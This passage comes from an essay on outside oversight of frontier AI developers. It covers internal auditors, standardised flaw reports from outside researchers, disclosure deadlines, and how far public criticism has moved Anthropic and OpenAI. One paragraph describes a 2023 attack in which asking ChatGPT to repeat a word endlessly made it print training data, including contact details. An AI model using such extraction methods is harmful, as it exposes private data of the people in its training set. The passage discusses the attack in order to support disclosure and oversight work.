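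Wiblin objects that the decision would depend on a single official and a single court. He suggests letting state attorneys general bring a case too. He also understands why Anthropic might not want to give the White House wide discretion, since parts of the Trump administration have been hostile to the company and could use the power to extract political favours. A strict test makes both such abuse and acting on an evaluator's warning harder. METR's acceleration report, for example, describes a significant risk with wide uncertainty, and a court might not accept that as proof of an imminent catastrophe.

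### Internal auditors

Embedded evaluators are one way to get information past a developer's managers. Another is an internal audit department, which Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed for frontier developers. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board of directors instead of the executives whose work they examine. Large banks and many listed companies already have them.

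An internal auditor would check whether a company's safety procedures work in practice. At OpenAI, an auditor could have gone to the board with the warnings about monitoring that two employees reportedly raised, when executives did not act on them. An internal auditor could also read Slack, speak to anyone and see a model's architecture without raising fears that the information would reach competitors.

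However, internal auditors work for the company and usually cannot publish what they find. Because the company chooses and pays them, they are not independent unless the board protects their budget and jobs, and even then they help little if the board agrees with the executives. NASA's safety staff had a similar weakness before the Columbia accident. Internal and embedded reviewers could compensate for each other's limits. For example, an outside evaluator might ask to see every internal audit finding from the past year and check which ones the company had dealt with.

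### Reports from outside researchers

Most people who find a flaw in an AI model are not embedded anywhere. They may be academics, security researchers or ordinary users. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI developers should borrow more from the way software companies handle reports of security flaws. They made three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard report that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the flaw.
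- Developers should accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not just security holes, and promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow reasonable rules.
- A shared body should pass each report to every company that the flaw may affect.

The promise matters because a developer's terms of service may forbid the tests researchers need to run. Someone who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could lose their account for asking it dangerous questions. The shared body matters because methods of getting past one model's safeguards often work on others. With such a body, lessons like the one Anthropic took from OpenAI's disclosure would also depend less on a company choosing to go public.

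A flaw in an AI model can be harder to confirm than one in ordinary software, because the model may respond differently to the same prompt. If a harmful answer appears on average once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer who tries the prompt 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999^1,000). Reports therefore need to include the number of attempts and how many of them produced the flaw. The developer may also be unable to remove the flaw with a single patch, because retraining a model to avoid one bad answer can change its other answers.

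A deadline for publication can still work. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly could make it print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published. But a researcher could not responsibly publish an AI flaw that would help someone build a weapon, even after the deadline. If the developer ignored a report of such a flaw, it would be better to take the report to a government body.

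### Does public criticism change AI developers?

Wiblin argues that public criticism of AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort people have put into it. He says this is because many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and recruit talented people. Critics can also act faster than legislators.

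His main recent example of a company under pressure is Anthropic, whose draft bill critics attacked fiercely online. Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, though he attributed this to communication. Anthropic then said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have a kill switch.

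Anthropic's shift on the standards for reviewers was a real concession for anyone who cares about outside review. But when Wiblin recorded his criticism, the company still had not offered to let states act on a review by halting the training or use of a dangerous model, which he considers the most important issue.

The episode also doesn't show that fear of losing staff was the cause. Anthropic needed support from legislators, and a bill that angered the states with AI laws would have been harder to pass. It was also preparing to sell shares. Separating these explanations would require knowing what employees said internally or whether job applicants withdrew. Wiblin's theory is plausible partly because his employer advises people on which jobs to take, so its criticism can reach potential recruits directly.

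OpenAI's quick retreat over its exit agreements supports the theory better, because every current employee had a personal interest in the terms. Even there, staff anger, embarrassment and legal risk all gave the company reasons to back down.

The timing of Anthropic's agreement with METR shows how hard it is to credit a particular critic with a change. Reuters revealed the dispute over publication rights in the same week that Anthropic announced METR's right to publish, but Reuters' source said the talks had already shifted by 8 October, several days before the story appeared. The researchers' letter in September or the evaluators' bargaining could have influenced the talks, or Anthropic may have known that journalists were asking questions.

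### When criticism changed little

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time its models reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete pointed out that the original promise had also included detailed tests to show when a model was approaching those thresholds.

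Obsolete updated its article to include Anthropic's explanation, but reported no change to the policy. A company needs to be able to revise a safety policy when it learns more, so the revision was not necessarily wrong. Anthropic had also disclosed it in a marked-up document linked from its website. Few people noticed until the model that would have triggered the promise was already out. Critics would have had a better chance of affecting the release in October 2024, when the company was changing the text.

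Criticism of METR's redacted report has also had limited results so far. McCandlish said that Anthropic had made the right decision but would continue to assess it, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis. That analysis might add useful evidence, but it would come from Anthropic rather than from the reviewer whose evidence Anthropic removed. OpenAI similarly responded to complaints about its assessors by promising to deepen the arrangement.

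Cases like these are easy to overlook because a company that does nothing usually gets less news coverage than one that changes its policy. A list of successful campaigns therefore overstates how often criticism works. A fairer method would be to list specific demands before their outcomes are known and record a year later which ones the company has met.

In these examples, companies gave way more readily on a contract clause or a reviewer's right to publish than on commercial secrets or control over their own models. Staff might be able to push them further if enough were willing to leave, but only while researchers are hard to replace. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, a developer may eventually be able to lose many of its researchers without falling behind. For now, losing them could instead set a developer back more, since a researcher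 gets far more done with AI.
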